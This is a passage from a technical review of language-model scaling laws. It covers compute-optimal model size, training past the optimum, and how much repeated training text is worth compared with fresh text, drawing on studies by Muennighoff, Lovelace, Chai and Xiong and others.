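The largest single change came from counting the compute of the network's last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count it. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models that Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90% for the smallest.

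Kaplan's warmup caused a different problem because it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. Small models had to train through all of it before they could learn efficiently, so they appeared to need many tokens per parameter. When Porian and colleagues set the warmup's length in tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent fell by another 0.1. Hoffmann had suspected the learning-rate decay, but it changed the exponent by only about 0.03. Finally, Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size, which brought the exponent to about 0.5 even with a constant learning rate after warmup.

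*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, reached a similar conclusion with much less compute. They calculated the effect of leaving the embeddings out of N, as Kaplan and colleagues did. A model shaped like Chinchilla's with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 20 million in total, while one with a billion non-embedding parameters has about 1.05 billion in total. The non-embedding count grows 100-fold but the total grows only about 52-fold, so leaving out the embeddings overstates how fast model size grows.

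Pearce and Song simulated training curves from the Chinchilla formula for 20 models within Kaplan's range of sizes, then analysed them with Kaplan's parameter count, which leaves out embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones, whereas the formula itself gives 0.46 and 0.51 when all parameters are counted. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a smaller effect, with exponents from 0.46 to 0.58.

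The two studies agree that Kaplan's count left out a part of the network that matters most in small models, and that the decay schedule was a minor factor. Only Porian and colleagues found the warmup problem. Their runs were about a thousand times larger than Pearce and Song's, though still much smaller than Hoffmann's. All of these distortions shrink with scale, because the last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute and any fixed warmup eventually becomes short relative to the run. So Kaplan's preference for larger models over more tokens was mostly an effect of measuring small models, and does not show that tokens matter less at large scale.

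### Training far past the compute-optimal point

The compute-optimal model is the best one for a given training budget, but users also pay each time they run it. Developers therefore often train a smaller model on many more tokens than the optimum. Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 290 tokens per parameter.

In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three corpora, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They left out any run that would have needed more tokens than its corpus contained, so no run repeated text.

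They rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute and the ratio D/N. If α and β are equal, replacing N by the square root of C/(6D/N), and D by the square root of (C/6) × (D/N), gives

L = E + [ a × (D/N)^η + b × (D/N)^−η ] / C^η

with η = α/2. Here a and b are constants. The first term in the brackets grows as the model becomes small for its token count, and the second grows as the tokens become few for its size. At any fixed ratio, the loss above the floor falls as the same power of compute. On a logarithmic graph the curves for different ratios should therefore be parallel lines, and that is what they observed from 20 to 640 tokens per parameter.

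To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to five small runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth trained an 11-million-parameter model at 320. The fit predicted to within 0.7% the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that took about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined. It was equally accurate for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, the results no longer followed the trend.

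Models with 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were also close to the best achievable loss for their compute. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, predicted loss also changes little near the optimum. With Chinchilla's compute, a model of 22 billion parameters trained on 4.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.988, which is 0.014 above that of the 70-billion-parameter model. A developer with three times as much fresh text can therefore train a model less than a third the size with a small increase in loss. The formula does not cover whether repeating the original 1.4 trillion tokens would do almost as well.

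### Grids that test the sum

The Chinchilla formula adds separate loss terms for model size and token count, so the gain from more tokens does not depend on model size. Going from 1.4 trillion to 14 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.043 whether the model has 70 million parameters or 70 trillion. Under Kaplan's joint law, more text barely helped a model too small to use it.

*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this property on two grids of training runs. One came from *Predictable Scale* (2025), which proposed a more complex law called Farseer. That grid has 404 runs with 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters and 1 billion to 512 billion tokens. The other was Meta's own and has 134 runs with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens.

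The researchers estimated how the gain from extra tokens changes as the model grows. If the two penalties simply add, that change is zero everywhere. In the Farseer grid it was not zero anywhere, and in most places larger models gained more from extra tokens. To allow for this, Videau and colleagues raised the sum to a power:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. If k is below 1, each penalty matters more when the other is small. The fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45 on the two grids.

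The new formula predicted runs outside the fitted range more accurately, though sometimes only slightly. For three large runs beyond Meta's grid, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. For seven runs beyond the Farseer grid, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla measurements, k was much closer to 1, and the new formula did about as well as the old one. An error of 5% on a loss near 2 is about 0.1 nats, more than twice the gain that the refit predicts from ten times the tokens, so the choice of formula can change the predicted loss by more than that gain.

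In the 70B example, with the rounded constants that Videau and colleagues fitted to Meta's grid, the plain sum predicts that ten times the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.06, and the version with k predicts about 0.14. Both formulas fit the same runs, so the grid alone leaves the benefit of more text at that scale uncertain by about a factor of two. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, because the 70-billion-parameter run needs about 600 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid.

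The floor, E, is just as uncertain. On the Farseer grid, the fitted E fell from 0.45 with the plain sum to 0.03 with the extra exponent. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that the floor is zero, because a small k and a high E both flatten the curve and no run was large enough to show which is responsible. The formulas also give different values for the best ratio of tokens to parameters. As compute grows, the best ratio falls on the Farseer grid and rises on Meta's, so 20 is not a universal constant.

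Grids can also fail because of which model sizes and token counts they combine. Developers who train every model at 20 tokens per parameter increase N and D together, so they cannot tell which increase lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted scaling laws to runs at one ratio and used the laws to predict the loss of runs at other ratios. On average, the Chinchilla form explained 78% of the variation in loss among those other runs, and Kaplan's form explained 50%. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can all lead to significantly different conclusions.

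### The value of a second pass

Even a grid of runs covering many ratios of model size to token count cannot be used to predict the effect of a second pass, because D still measures both the amount of text and the amount of training on it. Hoffmann and colleagues justified the term B/D^β as the penalty for both taking a limited number of training steps and using a limited sample of text. They based its expected shape on the theory of how fast step-by-step training converges, which concerns the amount of training more than the amount of text.

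Any formula that gives the same value when U and D are equal fits a single-pass grid equally well. Three examples are

B/D^β

B/U^β

B/(U^(β/2) × D^(β/2))

The three formulas make different predictions only when text repeats. Suppose a developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model on its 1.4 trillion tokens a second time. U stays at 1.4 trillion and D doubles to 2.8 trillion. With the refitted constants, the first formula predicts that the loss falls by 0.017, as if the second 1.4 trillion tokens were new. The second formula predicts no improvement, and the third predicts a fall of 0.009. The actual loss could be higher than all three predictions if the model overfits, which none of the formulas accounts for.

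Hoffmann and colleagues used the training loss, smoothed over nearby steps, in place of the held-out loss. This substitution works only while the text is new to the model, so a second pass over the data would also make their loss measurements unreliable.

Nominally single-pass experiments still repeat some data. Chinchilla's training passed over one large set of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, so about 9% of the tokens it processed were repeats. The runs in the grid were shorter and repeated almost nothing. Repetition may have had more effect on a DeepSeek study, which found that the best model size grew as C^0.578 on OpenWebText2, while Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.518 on the same corpus. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs used up the corpus, which has only about 30 billion tokens, and began repeating it. If repeated tokens improve a model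 less than fresh ones, extra training helps less and the best model is larger. Testing that explanation would take runs that increase D while U stays fixed.

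## Repeated text compared with fresh text at equal compute

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues published the first large set of language-model experiments that vary unique tokens and compute separately, and a journal version followed in 2025. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. Most of the text came from C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, and they repeated the main experiment on OSCAR, a noisier collection.

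Each smaller corpus was a subset of the larger ones, so the runs used different amounts of almost the same kind of text. The researchers reshuffled the text after every epoch and did not stop runs early. Each run's learning rate fell on a schedule that matched its planned length. Dropout stayed at 10% and weight decay at 0.1.

### Less unique text, same compute

One design shrinks the corpus while keeping model size and the number of tokens processed fixed, which also keeps compute fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues used it at three scales, each with about 20 processed tokens per parameter.

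| N | D | C | U at 1 epoch | U at 4 epochs | U at 44 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 55B | 9.3 × 10²⁰ | 55B | 14B | 1.25B |
| 4.2B | 84B | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 84B | 21B | 1.9B |
| 8.7B | 178B | 9.3 × 10²¹ | 178B | 44B | 4B |

They also trained models for 2, 3, 5, 7 and 14 epochs at each scale. The one-epoch run in each row used the same compute as the others and is their baseline.

Fresh text always gave the lowest loss, but the difference was tiny when text was repeated for only a few epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the model trained once on 178 billion tokens. This result is the source of the common rule that repeating text for up to about four epochs is almost as good as using fresh text.

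Scores on 19 language tasks followed a similar pattern. The researchers rescaled each score so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100, then averaged them.

| Epochs | 2.8B model | 4.2B model | 8.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 22.1 | 26.2 |
| 2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 |
| 7 | 19.7 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 19.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 |
| 44 | 14.1 | 15.2 | 18.3 |

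The scores in the first two columns are averages over five models with different random seeds, and most of their standard errors are below one point. On OSCAR, the rule held slightly less well for the smallest model, whose average score fell from 19.4 after one epoch to 18.2 after four, each with a standard error of about 0.5.

At 44 epochs the scores collapsed, and the held-out loss started to rise partway through training. A brief rise in loss does not always mean that scores will collapse. The developers of Galactica stopped training because the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch, but Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar small jumps at the start of new epochs in their largest models, and the loss soon began falling again.

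### More epochs and larger models, same text

The other design fixes the corpus at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion unique tokens and varies both the number of epochs and the model size. Its 164 models show how much a developer with ample compute can get out of a small corpus.

The Chinchilla rule matches a single pass over 100 million tokens with a model of about 7 million parameters, which reached a loss of 8.10. The lowest loss on the same text was 3.72, from a model about 20 times larger trained for nearly 60 epochs with more than a thousand times the compute. On 1.5 billion tokens, the loss fell from 4.36 to 2.86.

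Much of this gain comes from how little training the one-epoch runs received. With batches of 256 passages of 2,048 tokens, one pass over 100 million tokens gives about 190 updates. A loss of 8.10 is not far below the 10.8 that a model would get by giving every token equal probability, so almost any further training would have helped.

With 100 million tokens of training data, the loss rose at around 200 epochs and then fell again with further training, a pattern known as double descent. Models with more than 2 billion parameters did markedly worse on the same text than models with 200 million to 1 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues thought better regularisation would prevent this but did not test it.

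### The effective-data formula

To predict the loss of a repeated run, the researchers replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data. This is the quantity called U_eq above, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same loss in one pass. They assumed that every pass over the text is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before it. Then R epochs on U unique tokens are worth

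U_eq = U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

The terms after the first form a geometric series, which adds up to

(1 − δ)/δ × [1 − (1 − δ)^(R−1)]

Let K_U stand for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, K_U is close to 1/δ, and (1 − δ)^(R−1) is close to e^(−(R−1)/K_U). The formula becomes

U_eq = U × [1 + K_U × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/K_U))]

With one epoch, the exponential equals 1 and U_eq equals U, so the formula reduces to the ordinary Chinchilla formula. For a few epochs, U_eq is close to RU, so repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text. As R grows without limit, the exponential vanishes and U_eq approaches U × (1 + K_U). Under this formula, no number of epochs can bring the loss below that of a single pass over 1 + K_U times as much fresh text.

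Muennighoff and colleagues fitted K_U to 182 runs and got 15.39. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.06, so each pass is worth about 94% of the one before, and repetition can raise the effective data to at most 16.4 times the corpus. For a corpus of 2 billion tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Epochs | Processed tokens, D | Fresh equivalent, U_eq | Average value of a repeated token, η | Value of a token in the last epoch | Share of the fresh-text gain |
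|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4B | 3.9B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 8B | 7.5B | 0.91 | 0.85 | 96% |
| 10 | 20B | 15.6B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 93% |
| No limit | No limit | 32.8B | 0 | 0 | – |

The last column gives the fall in predicted loss from repeating the corpus as a share of the fall from the same number of fresh tokens, both measured from a single pass over 2 billion tokens. This share is higher than η because the token penalty shrinks only as the 0.353 power of the amount of text. At ten epochs, a repeated token is worth about three quarters of a fresh one, but repeating still achieves 93% of the fall from fresh text.

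Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that repeating text helps meaningfully up to about 16 epochs, and that returns then diminish very fast. They described repetition as worthless by 40 epochs, when another pass is worth about 8% as much as a pass over fresh text under the formula.

The formula cannot represent overfitting because its predicted loss can level off but never rise. It greatly underestimated the loss of the 44-epoch runs. The researchers left out most runs in which extra epochs or parameters hurt performance, arguing that a developer would stop training or use a smaller model.

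### Excess parameters and smaller models

Because the Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties separately, a larger model brings the same predicted gain however small the corpus is. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore discounted parameters too. They took N_U, the compute-optimal model size for a single pass over U tokens, and wrote

N_eff = N_U × [1 + K_N × (1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/K_N))]

for models larger than N_U. Smaller models keep their actual parameter count. In their fit N_U is 0.051 × U, or about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, and K_N is 5.31. A corpus of 2 billion tokens therefore suits a model of 102 million parameters. A model of a billion parameters trained on that corpus counts as one of 540 million, and no model can count as more than about 640 million.

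The full formula is

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/U_eq^β

K_N is smaller than K_U, so extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs. With little extra compute, the formula splits it evenly between parameters and epochs, as the Chinchilla rule does. With more extra compute, it gives epochs the larger share, so the best model is smaller and trains for longer than the Chinchilla rule implies.

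"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" compared two models, each trained on 25 billion unique tokens with about 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The Chinchilla rule gave 8.67 billion parameters and 7.1 epochs, and the paper's own formula gave 6.34 billion and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model had a lower loss (2.359 against 2.376) and a higher average task score (25.9 against 23.5). The formula also implied that the 120-billion-parameter version of Galactica should have had about 40 billion parameters and trained for 12.75 epochs instead of 4.25 at the same total compute, though nobody trained that smaller version.

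The ceiling depends heavily on the details of the fit. When the researchers removed the discount on parameters, K_U dropped from 15.4 to 2.9, which would put the ceiling at about four times the corpus. When they used the geometric series for both discounts instead of the exponential approximation, δ for text was 0.0104 and the ceiling was about 96 times the corpus. That version fitted slightly better than the published one, explaining 81% of the variation in loss instead of 78%. The runs clearly show that repeats lose value, but they do not determine the ceiling.

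### The 2026 reanalysis

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a flaw in how Muennighoff and colleagues set the base formula's constants, E, A, B, α and β. Muennighoff and colleagues took them from 54 of Hoffmann's data points on C4, not from their own runs, and held them fixed while fitting the discount constants K_U and K_N. The Hoffmann and Muennighoff studies both used C4, but they tokenized the text, prepared the data and trained the models differently, so constants from one may not suit the other.

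The single-epoch runs show the problem most clearly, because they repeat no data and the base formula alone should describe them. Lovelace and colleagues measured fit by R², the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains, where 1 is a perfect fit. (R² is unrelated to R, the number of epochs.) On the 29 single-epoch runs, the borrowed constants gave an R² of 0.711, and constants refitted to those runs gave 0.989.

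| Base formula | R², single-epoch runs | R², all 182 runs, no discounts | R², all 182 runs, both discounts | Fitted K_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed constants | 0.711 | 0.445 | 0.772 | 5.31 |
| Refitted constants | 0.989 | 0.861 | 0.931 | 3,294 |

With the borrowed constants, the discounts seemed to improve the fit greatly, but most of that improvement came from correcting for the poor base formula. With the refitted formula, the discounts add only 0.07. The constant for excess parameters also rises from 5.31 to 3,294, which is so large that the discount on parameters, on which the case for smaller models rested, has practically no effect.

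In the test with 25 billion unique tokens, the published formula predicts a loss of about 2.23 for the model with 8.67 billion parameters, but the measured loss was 2.376. This error of about 0.15 is nearly nine times the difference in loss between the two models that the test compared. The error is hard to see in the original graphs for the fixed-compute runs because Muennighoff and colleagues shifted each predicted curve to match the measured loss of the one-epoch run.

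Lovelace and colleagues found that the refitted formula favours larger models and fewer epochs than the Chinchilla rule does. In their own experiments, on up to 500 million unique tokens, the larger models trained for fewer epochs did better in all three comparisons. Their preferred formula replaces the discounts with a separate penalty for overfitting.

The refit is compatible with the original test, which the smaller model won. Lovelace and colleagues also published constants fitted to a slightly different selection of Muennighoff's runs. With those constants, the best model for the compute in the test has about 5.5 billion parameters if all the text is fresh. If only 25 billion unique tokens are available and K_U is 23.8, the value they fitted without a discount on parameters, the best model has about 6.7 billion parameters and trains for about nine epochs. The best model with repeated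 text is therefore larger than with fresh text, but still close to the 6.34-billion-parameter model that won. The winner was smaller only relative to the fresh-text optimum from the borrowed constants, 8.67 billion, which was too high.

The predicted best model size depends as much on the choice of formula as on the constants. With Lovelace and colleagues' most flexible overfitting penalty, fitted to the same runs, the best model has about 8.7 billion parameters, the size that did worse. With only one run of each size, a difference of 0.017 is too small to decide between these formulas.

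### What survives of the four-epoch rule

The measurements do not depend on any formula, so the reanalysis does not change them. At about 20 tokens per parameter, training on four epochs of the same text worked almost as well as training on fresh text for models with up to 8.7 billion parameters.

The refitted base formula can also express the 0.5% loss gap in tokens. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters, it predicts that increasing a single-pass corpus from 44 billion to 178 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.17 nats. The four-epoch run on 44 billion tokens ended only about 0.012 nats above the single-pass run on 178 billion. Three more passes over the old text therefore gave about 93% of the gain from four times as much text, and each repeated token had roughly the effect of 0.85 fresh tokens.

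Smaller models give a similar result for the second epoch but show that four epochs is not a universal limit. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared the repeated runs with measured single-pass curves. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens at every training budget. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh token after four to five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. The effective-data formula with K_U at 15.4 predicts that this happens after about 25 epochs, regardless of the budget. The two studies used different optimizers and training recipes, which may explain some of the gap.

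The evidence supports the ceiling less well than the rule. About a quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs that had a data-matched baseline ended with a higher loss than that baseline, which the effective-data formula rules out. Lovelace and colleagues estimated K_U at 7.8 from their own runs and at 23.8 or 38.7 from Muennighoff's runs, depending on whether the formula included a discount on parameters. These values put the ceiling anywhere from 9 to 40 times the corpus.

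Only a weaker form of the advice to scale epochs faster than parameters still holds. A developer with a fixed corpus and more compute should increase both at first, but the evidence for using most of the extra compute for more epochs came largely from the borrowed constants.

### Code as extra data

A developer who runs short of text can repeat it or add text of another kind. Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether Python code can stand in for fresh English text by replacing 10% to 90% of the C4 text with code that was new to the model. Every run used the same compute because the model stayed at 4.2 billion parameters and the total at 84 billion tokens.

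The comparison used task scores instead of loss, because a model trained mostly on code predicts code better and web pages worse. The average score was 22.1 with no code in the training data, 23.8 with half code and 19.3 with 90% code. Much of the gain came from bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles that require keeping track of people and objects. Its score rose from 0 to 23.2 with half code, probably because code teaches models to track changing states. Without bAbI, the average was 23.4 with no code and 23.8 with half code.

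The researchers concluded that adding code can double the amount of useful data for language tasks. They suggested that doubling a corpus with code and then training for four epochs would supply eight times as many tokens and work as well as eight times as much unique text. They did not train a model this way.

The results for the smaller model support the doubling less strongly. When code made up half the training data of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, its average score without bAbI fell from 22.0 to 20.1 with C4 and from 19.6 to 17.9 with OSCAR. Up to 10% code did no harm with C4, but it lowered the average by about a point with OSCAR, which already contains some code.

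The same study found that selecting text can matter more than adding it. The researchers kept only the quarter of C4 that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best, about 44 billion tokens, and repeated it for nearly two epochs. The resulting 4.2-billion-parameter model scored 25.3 on average, against 22.2 for models trained once on 84 billion unfiltered tokens. Removing documents that shared long passages with others did not help on C4. It left 21 billion tokens, and a model trained on them for four epochs scored 20.5. Both filters reduced the number of unique tokens at fixed compute, but one raised the score and the other lowered it, so the number of unique tokens alone does not determine how useful a corpus is.

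## How model size changes the value of repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues found that training for four epochs on the same text worked almost as well as training on fresh text in models of 2.8, 4.2 and 8.7 billion parameters. In the same year, another group found that repetition harms larger models more than smaller ones, and later experiments support both findings. The findings conflict mostly because some researchers gave a larger model the same corpus, while others gave it a proportionally larger one.

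### Larger models on the same corpus

Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, trained T5 models of 247 million, 783 million and 2.8 billion parameters on subsets of C4. Every run processed about 34 billion tokens, the same total as in the original T5 experiments. Some runs used 34 billion unique tokens once, some repeated 537 million tokens 64 times, and some repeated 134 million tokens 256 times.

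Repeating training text hurt larger models more than smaller ones. The smallest model's accuracy at filling in hidden text fell from 64.6% with fresh text to 61.7% with text repeated for 256 epochs. The 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on 134 million unique tokens did worse than the 783-million-parameter model trained on 537 million, although training it took about 3.6 times the compute.

A larger model has more parameters and also uses more compute per token, and either could cause the extra damage from repeated text. Xue and colleagues separated the two by changing the architecture. They halved the parameters at the same compute by using each layer twice, and doubled them at similar compute with a mixture-of-experts design. Repetition did more damage to the models with more parameters. When they kept the parameters fixed and raised compute two- and fourfold, accuracy improved slightly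 and the damage did not clearly grow. A mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 billion parameters also overfitted much like an ordinary model with 2.8 billion, although it used only a third of the compute. So overfitting in a mixture-of-experts model depends on all its parameters, even though its compute depends only on those each token uses.

These runs used no weight decay and, by default, no dropout. Adding 10% dropout raised the smallest model's accuracy after 256 epochs from 61.7% to 62.9%, but lowered its accuracy when trained on fresh text from 64.5% to 63.6%. The largest model needed 20% to 30% dropout. With dropout tuned, the accuracy of models trained on 134 million tokens kept improving up to 2.8 billion parameters, so a larger model does not necessarily do worse on a small corpus.

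The experiment covers only extreme repetition. Its smallest corpus had 0.5 unique tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 0.05 for the largest, compared with about five in Muennighoff's four-epoch runs. It also tested no epoch counts between one and 64, so it cannot show how model size affects the value of a second or fourth epoch.

### An overfitting penalty

Lovelace and colleagues trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict how the multi-epoch runs would perform if every token were new. The multi-epoch runs did worse than predicted. The shortfall grew faster than the number of extra epochs and was larger for larger models and smaller corpora.

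Their simplest formula adds one term for this shortfall:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

A repeated token therefore has two effects. It increases D, which lowers the third term, and it adds to the overfitting penalty in the fourth. The penalty is zero for a single epoch, doubles when the model doubles in size, and halves when the corpus doubles. With P at 0.023 nats, the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the 81 repeated runs. The effective-data formula, refitted to the same runs, explained 58%. A version with four fitted constants explained 99%, and its penalty is proportional to

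(R − 1)^1.68 × N^1.35 / U^0.85

The effective-data formula fits badly because its predicted loss can never rise with more epochs. U_eq is never smaller than U, so even if repeated tokens are worthless, the formula predicts the same loss as the data-matched baseline.

The next table applies both formulas to a corpus of 100 million tokens, using the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted. The penalty columns use the four-constant version, and losses are in nats per token.

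| Epochs | 50M model, with penalty | 500M model, with penalty | 500M model, effective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.79 | 4.26 | 4.26 |
| 2 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.57 | 3.48 |
| 8 | 3.71 | 3.77 | 3.28 |
| 16 | 3.58 | 5.17 | 3.16 |

The smaller model is still improving at 16 epochs. The larger one is better for the first four epochs, then overfits, and by 16 epochs is worse than it was after one, but the effective-data formula predicts steady improvement. A quarter of Chai and Xiong's repeated runs ended with higher loss than their data-matched baselines. Loss rose in the same way in these runs, in one case by 3.21 bpb.

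### Training the model that each law recommends

A formula that fits old runs well may still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed a corpus and a compute budget, worked out the best model size and number of epochs under each of three laws, and trained all three models. They scored the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats, so lower is better.

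| Unique tokens | Compute | Chinchilla, repeats count as fresh | Effective data | Four-constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500M | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500M | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

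The penalty law chose the best model each time. With 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, its choice beat the Chinchilla choice by 0.14 nats and the effective-data choice by 0.09. At half that compute, the best and worst models were only 0.025 nats apart, but the differences are probably still real, because repeat runs of two of the winning models gave perplexities within 0.04 of the originals. The penalty law's choices also had the lowest average loss on 19 language tasks.

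Doubling the compute on 500 million tokens made two of the three recommended models worse. The score of the model chosen by the Chinchilla law rose from 18.95 to 20.44 (lower is better), because some of the extra compute went to more epochs and the model overfitted. The best model used all of the extra compute for a larger size and also processed fewer tokens. It had 2.2 billion parameters and processed 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.7 per parameter, far below the Chinchilla ratio of 20. So a model can be very large for its corpus and still be the best use of the compute, provided that it trains for few epochs.

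### Reading the value of a repeated token from measured curves

Every law so far depends on a formula for fresh text, so an error in that formula distorts the estimated value of repeated text. Chai and Xiong tried to avoid this by reading U_eq, and from it η, directly off the measured single-pass curve for each model size.

In one example, a model of about 59 million parameters trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached 1.0308 bpb, and the same model trained once on 50 billion tokens reached 1.0296. A curve through four single-pass runs reaches 1.0308 at 46.2 billion tokens, so

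η = (46.2 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 0.85

This estimate is fragile because the curve is nearly flat at this point. Changing the loss of the repeated run by 0.002 bpb, about the smallest difference that Chai and Xiong treat as meaningful, can put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12. Using measured curves avoids the error from a fitted formula, but the noise in the runs remains.

The main grid covered five model sizes, each trained on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, over 1 to 16 epochs. How quickly epochs after the second lost value depended on the number of tokens per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, η fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. At 300, it fell only to about 0.65.

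The average value of a repeated token drops to half that of a fresh one after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs. Model size makes almost no further difference once D/N is fixed. The count rises with the budget because both the harm from repetition and the benefit of fresh text shrink as text becomes more plentiful, but the harm shrinks faster.

### One variable for the cost of repetition

To measure what a developer loses by lacking fresh text, Chai and Xiong used the excess loss. Across the whole grid, it depended on one quantity:

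z = (R − 1) × N / U

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bpb

Here N includes the embeddings. The variable z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, as in the one-constant penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. The fit explained 96% of the variation in the logarithm of excess loss among the 113 repeated runs whose excess was large enough to measure.

Take four epochs with 20 processed tokens per parameter, Muennighoff's best-known setting. The corpus is a quarter of the processed tokens, so it has 5 unique tokens per parameter. There are three extra epochs, and z is 3/5, or 0.6. The predicted excess loss is 0.0203 × 0.6^1.07, or about 0.012 bpb. Other numbers of epochs with the same compute give:

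| Epochs | Unique tokens per parameter | z | Excess loss, bpb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 12 | 0.29 |

Doubling the number of epochs multiplies z by four to six, because it halves the corpus and roughly doubles the number of extra passes. This is why training can look harmless at four epochs and can look disastrous at 16.

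### Three ways to enlarge a model

The formula for z explains why experiments with larger models give conflicting results. Model size enters z only through N/U, so the effect of a larger model depends on how the size of the corpus changes with it. Chai and Xiong tested three designs.

Eight model sizes were trained on the same 1 billion tokens of web text for up to 32 epochs, and the three smallest for up to 64. Because U is the same for every model, z grows in proportion to N. The table gives the held-out loss in bits per byte for six of the sizes.

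| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Lowest loss at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59M | 1.134 | 1.093 | 1.067 | 1.051 | 1.044 | 1.040 | No clear minimum by 64 epochs |
| 127M | 1.106 | 1.060 | 1.032 | 1.018 | 1.015 | 1.019 | 15.3 epochs |
| 252M | 1.084 | 1.035 | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.028 | 7.9 epochs |
| 511M | 1.095 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.025 | 1.087 | 5.8 epochs |
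| 1B | 1.070 | 1.006 | 0.979 | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 | 4.1 epochs |
| 2B | 1.054 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 | 3.6 epochs |

In these experiments, larger models began to overfit after fewer epochs, and then overfit more severely. The largest model still reached the lowest loss, after four epochs, so earlier overfitting is no reason to choose a smaller model when compute is plentiful.

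The table also shows which combination of model size and epochs worked best for a given amount of compute on a fixed corpus. Each model has about twice the parameters of the one above it, so training it for half as many epochs takes about the same compute. Among runs of about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, the best was the 127-million-parameter model trained for four epochs. Each time compute doubled, up to 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best run again used four epochs, with a model twice as large. The true best number of epochs could still change somewhat with compute, because the tested epoch counts are far apart and there was no bigger model to compare at the largest budget.

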